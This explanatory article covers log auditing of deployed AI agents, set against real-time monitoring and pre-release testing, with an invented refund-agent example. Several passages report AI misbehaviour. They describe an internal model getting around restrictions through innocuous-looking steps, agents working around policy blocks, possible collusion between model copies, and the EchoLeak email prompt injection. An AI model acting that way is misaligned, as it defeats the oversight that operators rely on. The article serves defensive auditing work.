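# Log auditing of deployed AI systems: checking recorded behaviour against stated requirements

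## What is a log audit of an AI system?

A log audit of an AI system is a systematic check of the stored records of its past behaviour against stated requirements. The system may be a chatbot, an agent (a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools such as a database or a payment service) or an automated decision system, such as one that scores loan applications. The word "audit" has a settled meaning outside AI. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and evaluating how far it meets a set of criteria. ISO calls an audit first-party if the auditor works for the organisation being audited, second-party if the auditor works for a customer or other interested party, and third-party if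 the auditor works for an independent body or regulator.

### Logs and transcripts

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a log as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". For AI systems, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of logged information: what went into the model (user messages, prompts, instructions), what came out (replies, written reasoning, tool calls), what the tools sent back, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. A log stores these in time order. A transcript is the part of a log that covers one session or task from start to finish. Papers on agents often call it a trajectory.

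Explaining a failure can require records of events outside the conversation in which it occurred. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer to an unsuitable product. To explain the failure, the bank would need the conversation, but also to know which version of the model was answering that day, which prompt templates and settings were active, who had approved the release, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many deployments those facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

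Developers tend to write logs for other developers to use in tracing faults. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these debugging logs from audit records, which are made as evidence. A debugging log holds loosely structured text. Developers choose what each piece of code records, and nothing guarantees that the log is complete or unaltered. An audit record follows a fixed schema so that someone with only partial access to the system can reconstruct what it did and on whose authority, perhaps years later. According to the paper, most production systems have a debugging log tagged for compliance.

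Here is a small transcript from an invented shop, which lets an AI agent handle customer support.

1. A customer asks for a $340 refund.
2. The agent reads the order.
3. The agent requests a supervisor's approval.
4. The agent issues the refund.
5. The approval arrives.
6. The agent emails a receipt. The entry omits the recipient's address.
7. The customer files a second complaint.
8. The log ends.

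Judged by its outcome, the refund went well, since the customer has the money and the supervisor agreed, but there was a problem in the steps. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make the same point about benchmark tests, which usually report only whether an agent passed or failed. One problem they list, which researchers found only by reading the logs, is that agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Their "log analysis" is broader than a log audit because it can address any question about an agent, including how capable it is, whereas an audit checks whether the system kept to particular requirements.

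### Where requirements come from

ISO defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". A log audit needs stated requirements, because two auditors working from an unwritten expectation are unlikely to reach the same finding. Suppose the shop has written down four rules for its agent.

- Rule A: no refund above $200 before approval.
- Rule B: every complaint is eventually answered.
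- Rule C: customer data goes only to the address on the account.
- Rule D: replies are courteous and accurate.

Rules like these can come from law, a contract, company policy, or the rules a developer publishes for its model. One rule may have several sources. Rule A looks like plain company policy. Rule C might restate a duty under data protection law. Rule D concerns accuracy, which can also be a legal matter. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot.

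Auditors need to take care when they use a developer's published rules as requirements. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out how the company's models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor business customers can override, from defaults, which they can. A departure from a default is not a violation if the user asked for it, and an auditor can only find that out if the log contains the user's and the business's instructions. OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as partly a target and does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly. The text also changes over time, so an auditor should check each transcript against the version that applied when it was recorded. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August 2026 that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits and removed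 guidance meant for older models, so a transcript from July should be checked against the earlier wording.

### Three kinds of rule

Rules differ in what is needed to check them. A program can check a structural rule from recorded fields. For rule C, it compares the address in the email entry with the address on the account. A temporal rule, such as rule B, concerns the order or timing of events. A judgement rule, such as rule D, needs interpretation because no field in the log records courtesy. Rule A is both structural and temporal because it contains an amount, which a program can read from a field, and an order of events.

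*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also counts rules about order as structural, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". This is reasonable, since a program can check such rules once the relevant events are recorded. But temporal rules deserve a separate name because the result can depend on events that have not happened yet.

Rules that call for judgement are hard to check with shortcuts such as keyword searches. To measure how often models refused to carry out steps in a set of cybersecurity tests, Dubois and colleagues first searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but reading the transcripts by hand showed that models refused in many different phrasings, some of which contained none of the obvious keywords. Courtesy would presumably be even harder to check this way. For grey areas, OpenAI's Model Spec provides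 considerations to weigh and sample replies that comply with or violate its rules. In one sample, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that dwells on whether the venture is ethical counts as a violation. Such examples leave auditors less room to disagree, though applying the rule still takes judgement.

Many practical requirements involve both a judgement and the order of events. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a support agent that must greet the customer warmly and state its identification number before discussing anything else. Checking the order is routine once it has been decided whether a given message was a warm greeting. The program, model or person that decides which facts hold at each step of a log is called the labeller, and its mistakes carry over into every result that depends on them.

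### Four kinds of result

Applying a rule to a log yields one of four results: kept, violated, open or undecidable.

Alamdari and colleagues define a log auditor as a procedure that returns a verdict on the log as it stands after each entry. Given entries p₁ to pₙ and a rule expressed as a function f, it computes f(p₁), then f(p₁, p₂), and so on up to f(p₁, …, pₙ). The auditor finds no violation of rule A after entries 1, 2 and 3. At entry 4 the agent refunds $340 with no approval on record, and the verdict becomes "violated". The verdict stays "violated" even after the approval at entry 5, because no later entry can make the approval come before the refund. If the shop had written "every refund above $200 has an approval", with no mention of order, the same eight entries would comply.

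If the approval had arrived before the refund, the result for this refund would be "kept". A later refund could still break rule A, so "kept" applies only to a stated set of events, such as the refunds in one transcript or one month.

Rule B gets a different verdict. It is open, which means the log ends before later events could settle whether the system kept the rule. If the refund counts as an answer to the customer's first complaint, the second complaint, at entry 7, still has no reply when the log ends, though the agent might have answered a minute later. Alamdari and colleagues call this verdict "Not violated or satisfied yet", a value taken from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Their example is a rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, which a company satisfies whether it pays at once or months later. If a rule requires only that something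 happen eventually, no log of finite length can prove a violation. With a two-day deadline, a log could prove one if it ran for more than two days after the complaint.

More time would not help with rule C, because the entry does not record where the receipt was sent. The verdict is undecidable, which means that the record lacks a field the rule depends on. Nian and colleagues prove that if a field that a rule requires is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the rule is undecidable, however many other events the log contains. The shop could therefore store every word its agent produced and still be unable to decide rule C.

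An auditor should not treat a gap like this as proof of a violation. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give an invented example in which a firm requires a recorded permission for each email its agent sends outside the firm with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains no permission, and the log of the server that issues permissions was lost during a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues argue that reporting a violation would be an error, because the permission may have been given even though no surviving record shows it. The auditor should instead report "undecidable" and name the record that would have settled the question. For the shop, that record might be its mail server's delivery log, and rule C becomes decidable if an auditor can obtain it.

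Checking Rule D requires interpretation. A program could check part of "accurate" by comparing the figure on the receipt with the refund, but a person or a language model has to read the replies and judge the rest. The result then falls under one of the same four headings, such as kept, violated, or impossible to determine if the log omits the text of the replies.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

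An auditor can do everything right and still be unable to decide whether the agent complied with Rule C, which is why three terms need to be distinguished. Nian and colleagues use *accountability* for the goal, which is that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility for violations. A system has *auditability* when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. *Auditing* is the activity of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility. A shop can have an auditable agent that it never audits, or commission a diligent audit that returns undecidable verdicts because the agent's records are too thin.

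An AI system has to be auditable before anything goes wrong, because missing information can't be added to a log afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning, and that deployers configure it for their setting and protect the logs from tampering. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five conditions, one of which is the ability to check rules against the record.

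Their central claim is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This is nearly true by their definition of accountability, because a verdict on a particular action needs evidence of that action. If accountability is understood more loosely, the claim is too strong. Ojewale and colleagues point out that external audits and investigative reporting have been central to exposing discriminatory AI systems, usually with little access to internal logs. Outsiders can test a system to establish that it treats one group worse than another, but they can't establish this way why it turned down a certain applicant on a certain day, or who had approved the version that did so.

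Log audits may still be needed even if models become better behaved. Nian and colleagues argue that many failures of deployed agents come from changing tools, outside services and human approvals rather than from the model. The shop's refund is partly an example, because a faster supervisor would have prevented the breach of rule A, but the agent could also have prevented it by waiting.

### The steps of an audit

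The auditor first fixes the scope. Zhao and colleagues list four things to specify before reaching a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the decision rule. The claim "Our agent is safe" does not specify these. In their example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email", but the checkable version covers only emails with attachments sent in March, under version 3 of one policy, which lets a person approve a batch of documents in advance.

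Next the auditor obtains the records, often from several parties, because the operator may hold the agent's log while another team or company holds the payment or email records. Dubois and colleagues recommend organising everything into a searchable database and then reading some transcripts by hand before automating anything. Their guide is for research, and its advice to filter out incomplete runs is poorly suited to an audit, because an interrupted session may be the one in which a complaint went unanswered.

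The auditor then checks whether any records are missing or have been changed. A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect later changes, but it does not reveal events that the system never recorded.

The auditor then applies the rules, using a program to check structural or temporal rules and human or model judgement for the rest. If the log is large, the auditor may examine only a sample. ISO treats sampling as the normal case because every audit has limited time and resources.

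The auditor then estimates the check's error using two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of compliant records that it flags. Which matters more depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for coding agents that deleted a database. Such events are rare, so a person can easily review the flagged cases and discard the false alarms, and sensitivity therefore matters more.

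The last step is the report. ISO places it after the findings and conclusions, and follows it with a check on what the organisation did in response. The shop's report would give the results for rules A to D with the log entries that support them, and state how the auditor judged courtesy and accuracy. It would mark rule B as open at the time of the last entry and list the missing recipient address under rule C. Zhao and colleagues advise reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the agent's conduct, and the shop's missing address should be reported the same way.

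## How does a log audit differ from monitoring in real time?

Real-time monitoring checks behaviour while it happens, early enough to block or change it. The shop, for example, could have checked rule A, which forbids refunds above $200 before approval, when its agent asked to pay out $340. A program between the agent and the payment service would have found no approval on record and held the refund. A log audit would apply the same rule after the agent had acted, when the available evidence and remedies are different.

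### Monitors and auditors

Alamdari and colleagues define monitors and log auditors in terms of the same function. Let I be the set of possible inputs to an AI system and O the set of possible outputs. Each step pairs one input with one output, and a history is a sequence of steps. An assessment property is a function

f : (I × O)⁺ → V

that gives a value to every non-empty history. V might contain verdicts such as "violated", or it might contain numbers, such as how often some event has occurred. A monitor is a program that computes f, so it takes the history so far and returns one verdict. A log auditor applies f to every prefix of a stored history, meaning every opening stretch of it, and so returns a list of verdicts.

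A monitor run once at the end of the shop's log returns only "violated" for rule A. The auditor's list also shows that the breach occurred at entry 4.

Alamdari and colleagues observe that any monitor can be used to build a log auditor. The auditor calls the monitor on the first step of the log, then on the first two steps, and so on to the end. If the monitor rereads the earlier steps on every call, a log of n steps takes n(n + 1)/2 step-readings, which is 36 for the shop's log and about half a million for a log of a thousand steps. A monitor can avoid this rereading by updating a record of what the rule still requires after each step, as their own checking algorithm does.

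Taken literally, the definitions also imply that an auditor rerun after every step would be a monitor, because the last verdict in the auditor's list is the monitor's verdict. But the definitions cover only one rule and one history, and they set no limit on how long f may take to compute. Rerunning the auditor after every step fails in practice because real audits go beyond a single rule and a single history, and they can take weeks.

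A monitor in this formal sense doesn't necessarily prevent violations. If it computes f after the refund has gone out, it can only raise an alarm. Alamdari and colleagues therefore define two further kinds. A predictive monitor estimates the probability of a violation within the next k steps, for example by having the model generate several continuations and counting how many break the rule. An intervening monitor acts on such an estimate. It can discard the proposed output and sample another, add a reminder of the rule to the prompt, or hand the next step to a safer model.

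### What an auditor can use and a monitor cannot

An auditor can judge a step using records of what happened later. Suppose the agent tells a customer on Tuesday that the money will arrive by Friday. Nobody can know on Tuesday whether that is accurate, but an auditor can check the message against the bank's records the following week. A monitor that kept running could make the same check on Friday, but that would be too late to change the message.

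*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing more of a recorded agent run helps detectors tell failed runs from successful ones. Each detector received the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each run, then the whole run. Their score was AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. For a detector that used the length of a run and the dependencies between its steps, AUC on 376 coding runs rose from 0.738 with a quarter of the run to 0.803 with all of it. On 660 runs of airline and retail tasks, it rose from 0.625 to 0.662. A detector with more features barely improved on the coding runs, going from 0.808 to 0.814.

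Hindsight helped these detectors modestly, and one of them hardly at all. But the benchmark tested whether they could detect failed tasks rather than broken rules. When a rule requires something to happen eventually, later log entries can show whether it was followed.

An auditor can also apply rules written after the behaviour took place. If the shop decides in June that its agent must not offer discounts to customers who threaten bad reviews, it can search the logs from January to May for such offers. It shouldn't report them as violations, since no rule forbade them then, but it can learn how common the practice was and which customers it affected. A monitor can only enforce the new rule from June onwards.

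Some requirements concern how an agent treats users relative to one another. Suppose the shop requires its agent to treat similar complaints alike, whatever the customer's name or command of English. A single transcript can't show a violation, because a refusal is unequal only if another customer with a similar complaint got a refund. Checking this rule therefore requires a function that takes a collection of histories, while f takes only one.

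Security work has a similar problem with agents that act together. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which concerns AI agents on high-performance computers, compares five defences on four attack traces. Analysing each agent separately missed all four attacks because each agent's behaviour looked plausible on its own. A verifier that also correlated behaviour across agents caught all four, but it applied other checks too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation. The verifier took only about 0.06 milliseconds per trace on average, which suggests that a live monitor could also compare agents if it had access to all their records. It still couldn't compare today's customer with one who arrives next month.

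Finally, an auditor can use checks that are too slow or expensive to run before every action. For example, two people can read the same reply and discuss whether it was courteous. An auditor can also tolerate more false alarms, because each one just takes up some of a reviewer's time, whereas a live check that wrongly flags a refund makes a customer wait for money they are owed. The auditor can therefore set a lower threshold for flagging and catch more real violations.

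### What an audit gives up

An auditor finds the early refund only after the shop has paid it. The audit may help the shop recover the money or repair the agent, but it can't prevent that breach or any others that happen before the audit. If the agent pays three refunds a day without waiting for approval, a shop that audits monthly could have about ninety by the time it finds the first.

An auditor also can only use data that some system captured, whereas a live check could have refused to send the receipt until the log entry contained the recipient's address. Nian and colleagues describe a way to recover some information without logs. The method plants statistical signals in the text that each agent generates, so that an auditor with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or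 pieces of words). But the operator has to plant the signals beforehand, and Nian and colleagues say the method can't check whether a rule was followed.

The remaining cost is delay. Nian and colleagues define *audit detection latency* as

t_detect − t_violate

where t_violate is the time of the earliest action that breaks the rule, and t_detect is the earliest time at which the record is enough to establish the violation. This clock stops even if nobody has read the record. The full delay from violation to finding adds the wait until someone does:

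t_find − t_violate = (t_detect − t_violate) + (t_find − t_detect)

Suppose the agent pays the refund at 10:00 on Monday, and the shop keeps approvals in a separate system that copies its records to the log at midnight. Until midnight an auditor can't rule out an approval that hasn't reached the log yet, so the latency is fourteen hours. If the next audit is three weeks later, those three weeks make up nearly all of the delay. Auditing more often would shorten the three weeks, but the shop would have to change how it records approvals to shorten the fourteen hours.

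### Before deployment, during execution and afterwards

Nian and colleagues compare three points at which someone can check an agent, and argue that none of them is enough alone.

| When | What the checker can see | What the checker cannot see | What the checker can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Code, configuration and third-party components | What the agent will do in use | The design, including what the system logs |
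| During execution | Live actions that pass through the checkpoint | Actions that bypass the checkpoint, and later events | The action itself, and the record of it |
| Afterwards | Surviving records from every system involved | Anything that no system recorded | Future behaviour, and redress for past harm |

A review of the shop's code before launch could have revealed that the email tool didn't log recipients, but not that the agent would one day pay a refund without waiting. An auditor reading the log afterwards can see the refund but can't recover the missing address.

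A check during execution can both stop an action and record it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) builds a checkpoint that intercepts each tool call before it runs, extracts all the text in its arguments, scans that text for 22 patterns associated with attacks or leaks of personal data, and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to decide. The agent pauses for up to five minutes while a call is on hold.

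The checkpoint added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. Yuan and colleagues compare this with the one to thirty seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. The checkpoint blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled an attack.

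These figures show that checking recorded fields and known patterns is fast enough to do live. They are much weaker evidence of how the checkpoint would perform against new attacks, since the 48 came from documented techniques, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss unfamiliar variants. The checkpoint also can't detect calls made outside the software it is attached to. Pattern matching can't determine whether a reply is courteous, so a live check of rule D would probably need a second language model, which could add seconds to each reply. Nian and colleagues use the same figures to argue that runtime checks are practical, but the two papers share authors, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the case.

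Runtime checks help a later auditor by recording events that a log of completed actions would omit. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy block, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way around the policy. A checkpoint that records the blocked attempt, the rule that blocked it and the approval gives the auditor the whole sequence.

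The auditor should still apply the rules independently rather than just count the checkpoint's decisions. Otherwise, the audit would repeat any mistake in the checkpoint's version of a rule.

The record is only useful if it survives failures in parts of the system. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a checkpoint that stores each decision before returning it, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and disconnected the services the checkpoint depends on, in 70 runs totalling 155,946 requests, and found no returned decision missing from the record. Storing the decision took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. For one customer organisation, the checkpoint could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Shaw made these measurements on one laptop, so they are a better guide to where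 the overhead arises than to how large it would be elsewhere.

Such a record lists decisions, not completed actions. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of the total, reached the agent's software after it had stopped waiting, and another 287 requests got no answer even though the checkpoint had recorded a decision. If the shop's checkpoint recorded "allow" for a refund, the auditor would still need the payment service's records to know whether the money moved.

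The operator also has to choose what happens when the checkpoint is unavailable. The software can refuse the action, or let it go ahead and record that it ran unchecked. The product Shaw tested lets the action go ahead by default, so customers still get their refunds during an outage, but nobody checks those refunds until the later audit.

### Delayed review

Delayed review, in which an automated system checks each transcript minutes or hours after it ends, will suit many operators because it is faster than a quarterly audit and doesn't make every action wait for a verdict. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, describes such a system for agents that write code for OpenAI's own staff. A language model, at the time GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each transcript in full, including tool calls and the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI sent the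 more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system covered tens of millions of transcripts in five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming, where an agent covertly pursues aims its operators would reject.

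That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 transcripts. A rate this low could mean that misconduct was rare or that the monitor missed much of it, and OpenAI has only weak evidence about which. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and others. But employees report what they happen to notice, and behaviour that is obvious to a busy programmer is probably obvious to the monitor too. Neither count includes cases that both missed. Planting known violations among the transcripts and counting how many the monitor flagged would be a better test of its sensitivity.

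A model might also overlook misconduct by another copy of itself. OpenAI ran several monitors over each transcript, including older models, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Checking each transcript several times is easier when no user is waiting for the answer.

Thirty minutes is still long enough for an agent to delete or publish files. SecurityBrief New Zealand noted that lower latency could eventually allow checks before actions take place, and OpenAI has since moved in that direction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor that checks a session as it unfolds and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI built it after an internal model, designed to work alone for long periods, got around restrictions through steps that each looked acceptable. The monitor therefore has to assess the sequence of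 steps so far, much as an auditor would. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been tuning them to interrupt users less.

Reading this much live takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced further monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The system covers all training and evaluation runs in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It needs roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Whether a 30-minute alert counts as real-time monitoring depends on the task. It comes too late to stop a refund that takes a second, but in a week-long run it leaves time to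 stop almost everything that would have followed.

### Testing before release

A log audit also differs from pre-release testing because it examines how the system handled inputs that arose during deployment, rather than inputs chosen by testers.

Because testers choose the inputs, they can try a dangerous request without putting a customer at risk, and can repeat a rare situation a thousand times. They can also send two complaints that differ only in the customer's name to check whether the name affects the outcome, while a log rarely contains such a pair.

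But test results don't directly give the rate of violations in use. Suppose the shop's agent breaks rule A in 10% of conversations about refunds above $200 and never in any other. If half of the test conversations concern large refunds, the agent breaks the rule in 5% of test conversations. If only 2% of real conversations do, the rate in use is 0.2%. A complete log reflects the mix of requests that customers made. It contains no evidence about requests that nobody has made yet, so a log with no violations from a quiet January is a poor guide to how the agent will behave during the Christmas rush.

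Testers may also fail to think of the situations that matter. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations of its internal model did not capture the failures that appeared when staff began using it. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The comparison is inexact because the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour and OpenAI could only imperfectly reconstruct the original conditions. An auditor who works from the stored log avoids this problem because the log contains what the model did the first time.

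## What must a record contain before a rule can be checked against it?

The shop's log has an entry for everything its agent did, but an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed rule C, which governs where customer data may go, because the entry for the receipt omits the recipient. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions a record must meet before an audit can reach a defensible verdict, and propose measures for each. They derive these conditions from what a verdict has to establish: the action, its context, whether the action complied, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration.

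### The five conditions

*Action recoverability* means that an auditor can reconstruct each action that matters to the operator's policies, such as a tool call, a payment or an approval. The action coverage rate is the share of those actions that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity (RF) looks only at the n actions that do appear, and averages how much of each one survives:

RF = (1/n) × Σᵢ (needed fields recorded for action i ÷ fields needed for action i)

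The shop's transcript contains five such actions: reading the order, requesting approval, paying the refund, receiving the approval and emailing the receipt. All five appear, so coverage is 1. Suppose each action needs four fields to be reconstructed, and only the email's recipient address is missing. Record fidelity is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 5 = 0.95. A log would fail only on action recoverability if it recorded every query to the customer database but omitted the search terms and results, and no rule depended on them.

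*Lifecycle coverage* concerns the phases of a run, such as retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers. It is measured by the share of phases that an auditor can identify and by the "gap burden", the total length of the missing phases. The second measure is useful because the first ignores length, so a log that lacks one phase in ten scores 0.9 whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand. Suppose the agent asks the payment service for the same refund twice. If the log holds both requests in full but doesn't mark the second as an automatic retry, it fails only on lifecycle coverage, and the auditor can't tell whether the agent decided to pay twice. An unmarked gap may also mean either that no retry took place or that nobody recorded one. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as unsolved.

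The shop's log fails the *policy checkability* condition. The main measure is the share of structural rules that can be decided from the record. Rule A can be decided (the agent broke it) and rule C can't, so the score is one half. Rule D isn't counted because it needs judgement, and rule B isn't counted because the scheme has no verdict for a rule that is still open. If the shop had set a minimum record fidelity of 0.9, and its log was otherwise in order, policy checkability would be the only condition it failed. The other measure is audit detection latency, the delay before the record is enough to establish a violation.

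*Responsibility attribution* means tracing an action from whatever carried it out back to whoever started it. Attribution completeness is the share of actions with an unbroken chain, and attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered. Suppose a customer's request goes to a reception agent, which passes it to a refunds agent, which calls a payment tool. If the log records only the tool and the customer, it scores one link out of four, because the count starts at the tool and works backwards until the first gap. That log could still be enough to show that the payment broke rule A.

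*Evidence integrity* depends on whether someone could alter the record unnoticed. Nian and colleagues grade it on four levels, from no protection up to digitally signed entries, and also measure how long verification takes. An otherwise perfect log fails on integrity if any engineer can edit the database table that stores it.

A run counts as auditable if its scores pass thresholds that the operator chooses. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set these thresholds, and they haven't yet measured all five conditions on one deployed system. Most of the scores also require knowing what happened, so they are easier to compute in a test than in an audit where the log is the only evidence. An average score can also be high even when the log omits something essential, as with the shop's 0.95. An operator would do better to start from each rule and work out which fields it needs.

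### Why one missing field can be decisive

Nian and colleagues state as a formal proposition that a structural rule is undecidable if at least one field it requires is missing from the record of every step that could supply evidence about the rule. These steps include those, such as approvals, that happen before or after the action itself.

The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. An auditor needs every field in F to decide the rule, but has at most the pooled information that the record preserves about the steps in S. If any field in F is missing from that pool, the auditor can't decide the rule.

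Two days at the shop could be identical except that on one the receipt goes to the address on the account, and on the other it goes to a stranger. Since the log omits the recipient, it would be the same for both days. An auditor working only from that log, however capable, would have to give the same answer for both, and an answer of "kept" or "violated" would be wrong for one of them.

For rule C, F contains the address on the account and the address that received the email. Entry 2, which records the agent reading the order, may supply the account address. No entry supplies the address that received the email, so the proposition applies.

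Whether a rule "requires" a field depends on the case. Rule A needs the time of the approval if the refund is $340, but a $150 refund complies whether or not anyone approved it, so a missing approval field doesn't matter there. A rule can also be undecidable even when every field it needs appears somewhere in the log. If the log had recorded the recipient of an earlier shipping notice, the pool would contain a recipient's address and the proposition would no longer apply, but the auditor still wouldn't know where the receipt went. The shop therefore needs to record the recipient of every email that contains customer data.

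### What to record

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the possible causes of an incident into flaws in the system, circumstances of its use, and errors in how the agent handled information. They then ask what evidence an investigator would need to distinguish these causes.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their case study. It was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem. The public advisories describe the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a trusted request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. To investigate further, they would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate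 prompts, the outputs, the model's written reasoning, and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

The table combines their recommendations with the needs of a rule-by-rule audit.

| What to record | What it helps an auditor establish |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of each component, including filters | Where an error entered |
| The full prompt the model received, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | What the agent knew and what its instructions were |
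| Tool calls with arguments, results and error messages | What the agent attempted and what happened |
| Retries, blocked attempts and refusals | Whether the agent complied at once or worked around a block |
| Approvals, with the approver, time, action and decision | Whether permission covered the action and came before it |
| Handovers between agents, with the authority passed on | Who was responsible and within what limits |
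| Model version and settings, such as the random seed | Whether an update changed the behaviour, and how to reproduce it |
| The version of each rule then in force | What the agent was required to do that day |
| Times and shared identifiers | Which records belong together |

Kirgis and colleagues note that in benchmark tests, an agent's instructions come from the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider, which can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received. The shop would have a similar problem if it stored its prompt template, the customer's message and the order details separately. It should also store the assembled prompt as sent, although it may not be able to record instructions that the provider adds later.

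Tools have a state as well as inputs and outputs, and Ezell and colleagues recommend recording details of it, such as the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the agent uses it. Without those details, an auditor who reads the instruction "remove the last item" may not be able to tell which item it referred to.

Approval records need similar detail. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software security organisation, that audit logs record the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the decision. Without the parameters, an auditor might see that a supervisor approved this customer's refund but not whether the approval was for $34 or $340.

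A log entry such as "payment executed" contains none of this, as Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*. Their early draft, an informational document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes separate records for conversations, actions, delegations and permission changes. By putting the permission records in order, an auditor could work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. The service that performs an action would also record the request as received, so the auditor needn't rely on the agent's account. For rule C, the mail server would record the recipient's address. Kuehlewind and Birkholz don't report a test of this design.

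A model's history before and between conversations also matters. Ojewale and colleagues propose that software automatically record the start of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular use), evaluation results, completed deployments and changes to their configuration, among other events. People would record approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements about matters such as licensing, each with a reason and a scope. A sector could then require, for example, that an approval precede every deployment, and an auditor could check this like any other temporal rule.

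One of their invented scenarios concerns a hospital whose AI assistant drafts notes after appointments. The hospital notices that patients with abnormal test results are getting late follow-ups. Its reviewers need to know which version and prompt template were active at each affected appointment, and how often doctors accepted a draft almost unedited. Nian and colleagues object that this kind of trail tracks the model and omits the agent's tool calls, retries and delegations. The two kinds of record complement each other, provided every transcript carries an identifier for the deployment that produced it. Even together, they mainly show the order of events. Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail doesn't explain what caused an event, so if complaints rise the day after a prompt change, the change is a possible cause that reviewers still need to test.

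### Recording how people and AI divided the work

Suppose a company's software ranks job applicants and a recruiter confirms each rejection. The log contains the applications, the rankings, the model version and 200 confirmations, each with the recruiter's name and the time. This may be enough to show that a person confirmed every rejection, but it doesn't show whether the recruiter read any of the applications.

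*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, calls this kind of omission the "interaction-trace gap". It argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in how people and AI systems share a task, which a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors can miss. It proposes recording six further things:

- authority transitions, when control passes between a person and the system
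- the system's declared role and its observed role, for instance if it was meant to advise but in practice decided
- oversight checkpoints, where a person reviews the work or could step in
- repair episodes, in which someone corrects an error or misunderstanding
- grounding signals, which indicate whether the person and the system were working from the same understanding
- final decision ownership, meaning who made the decision in the end

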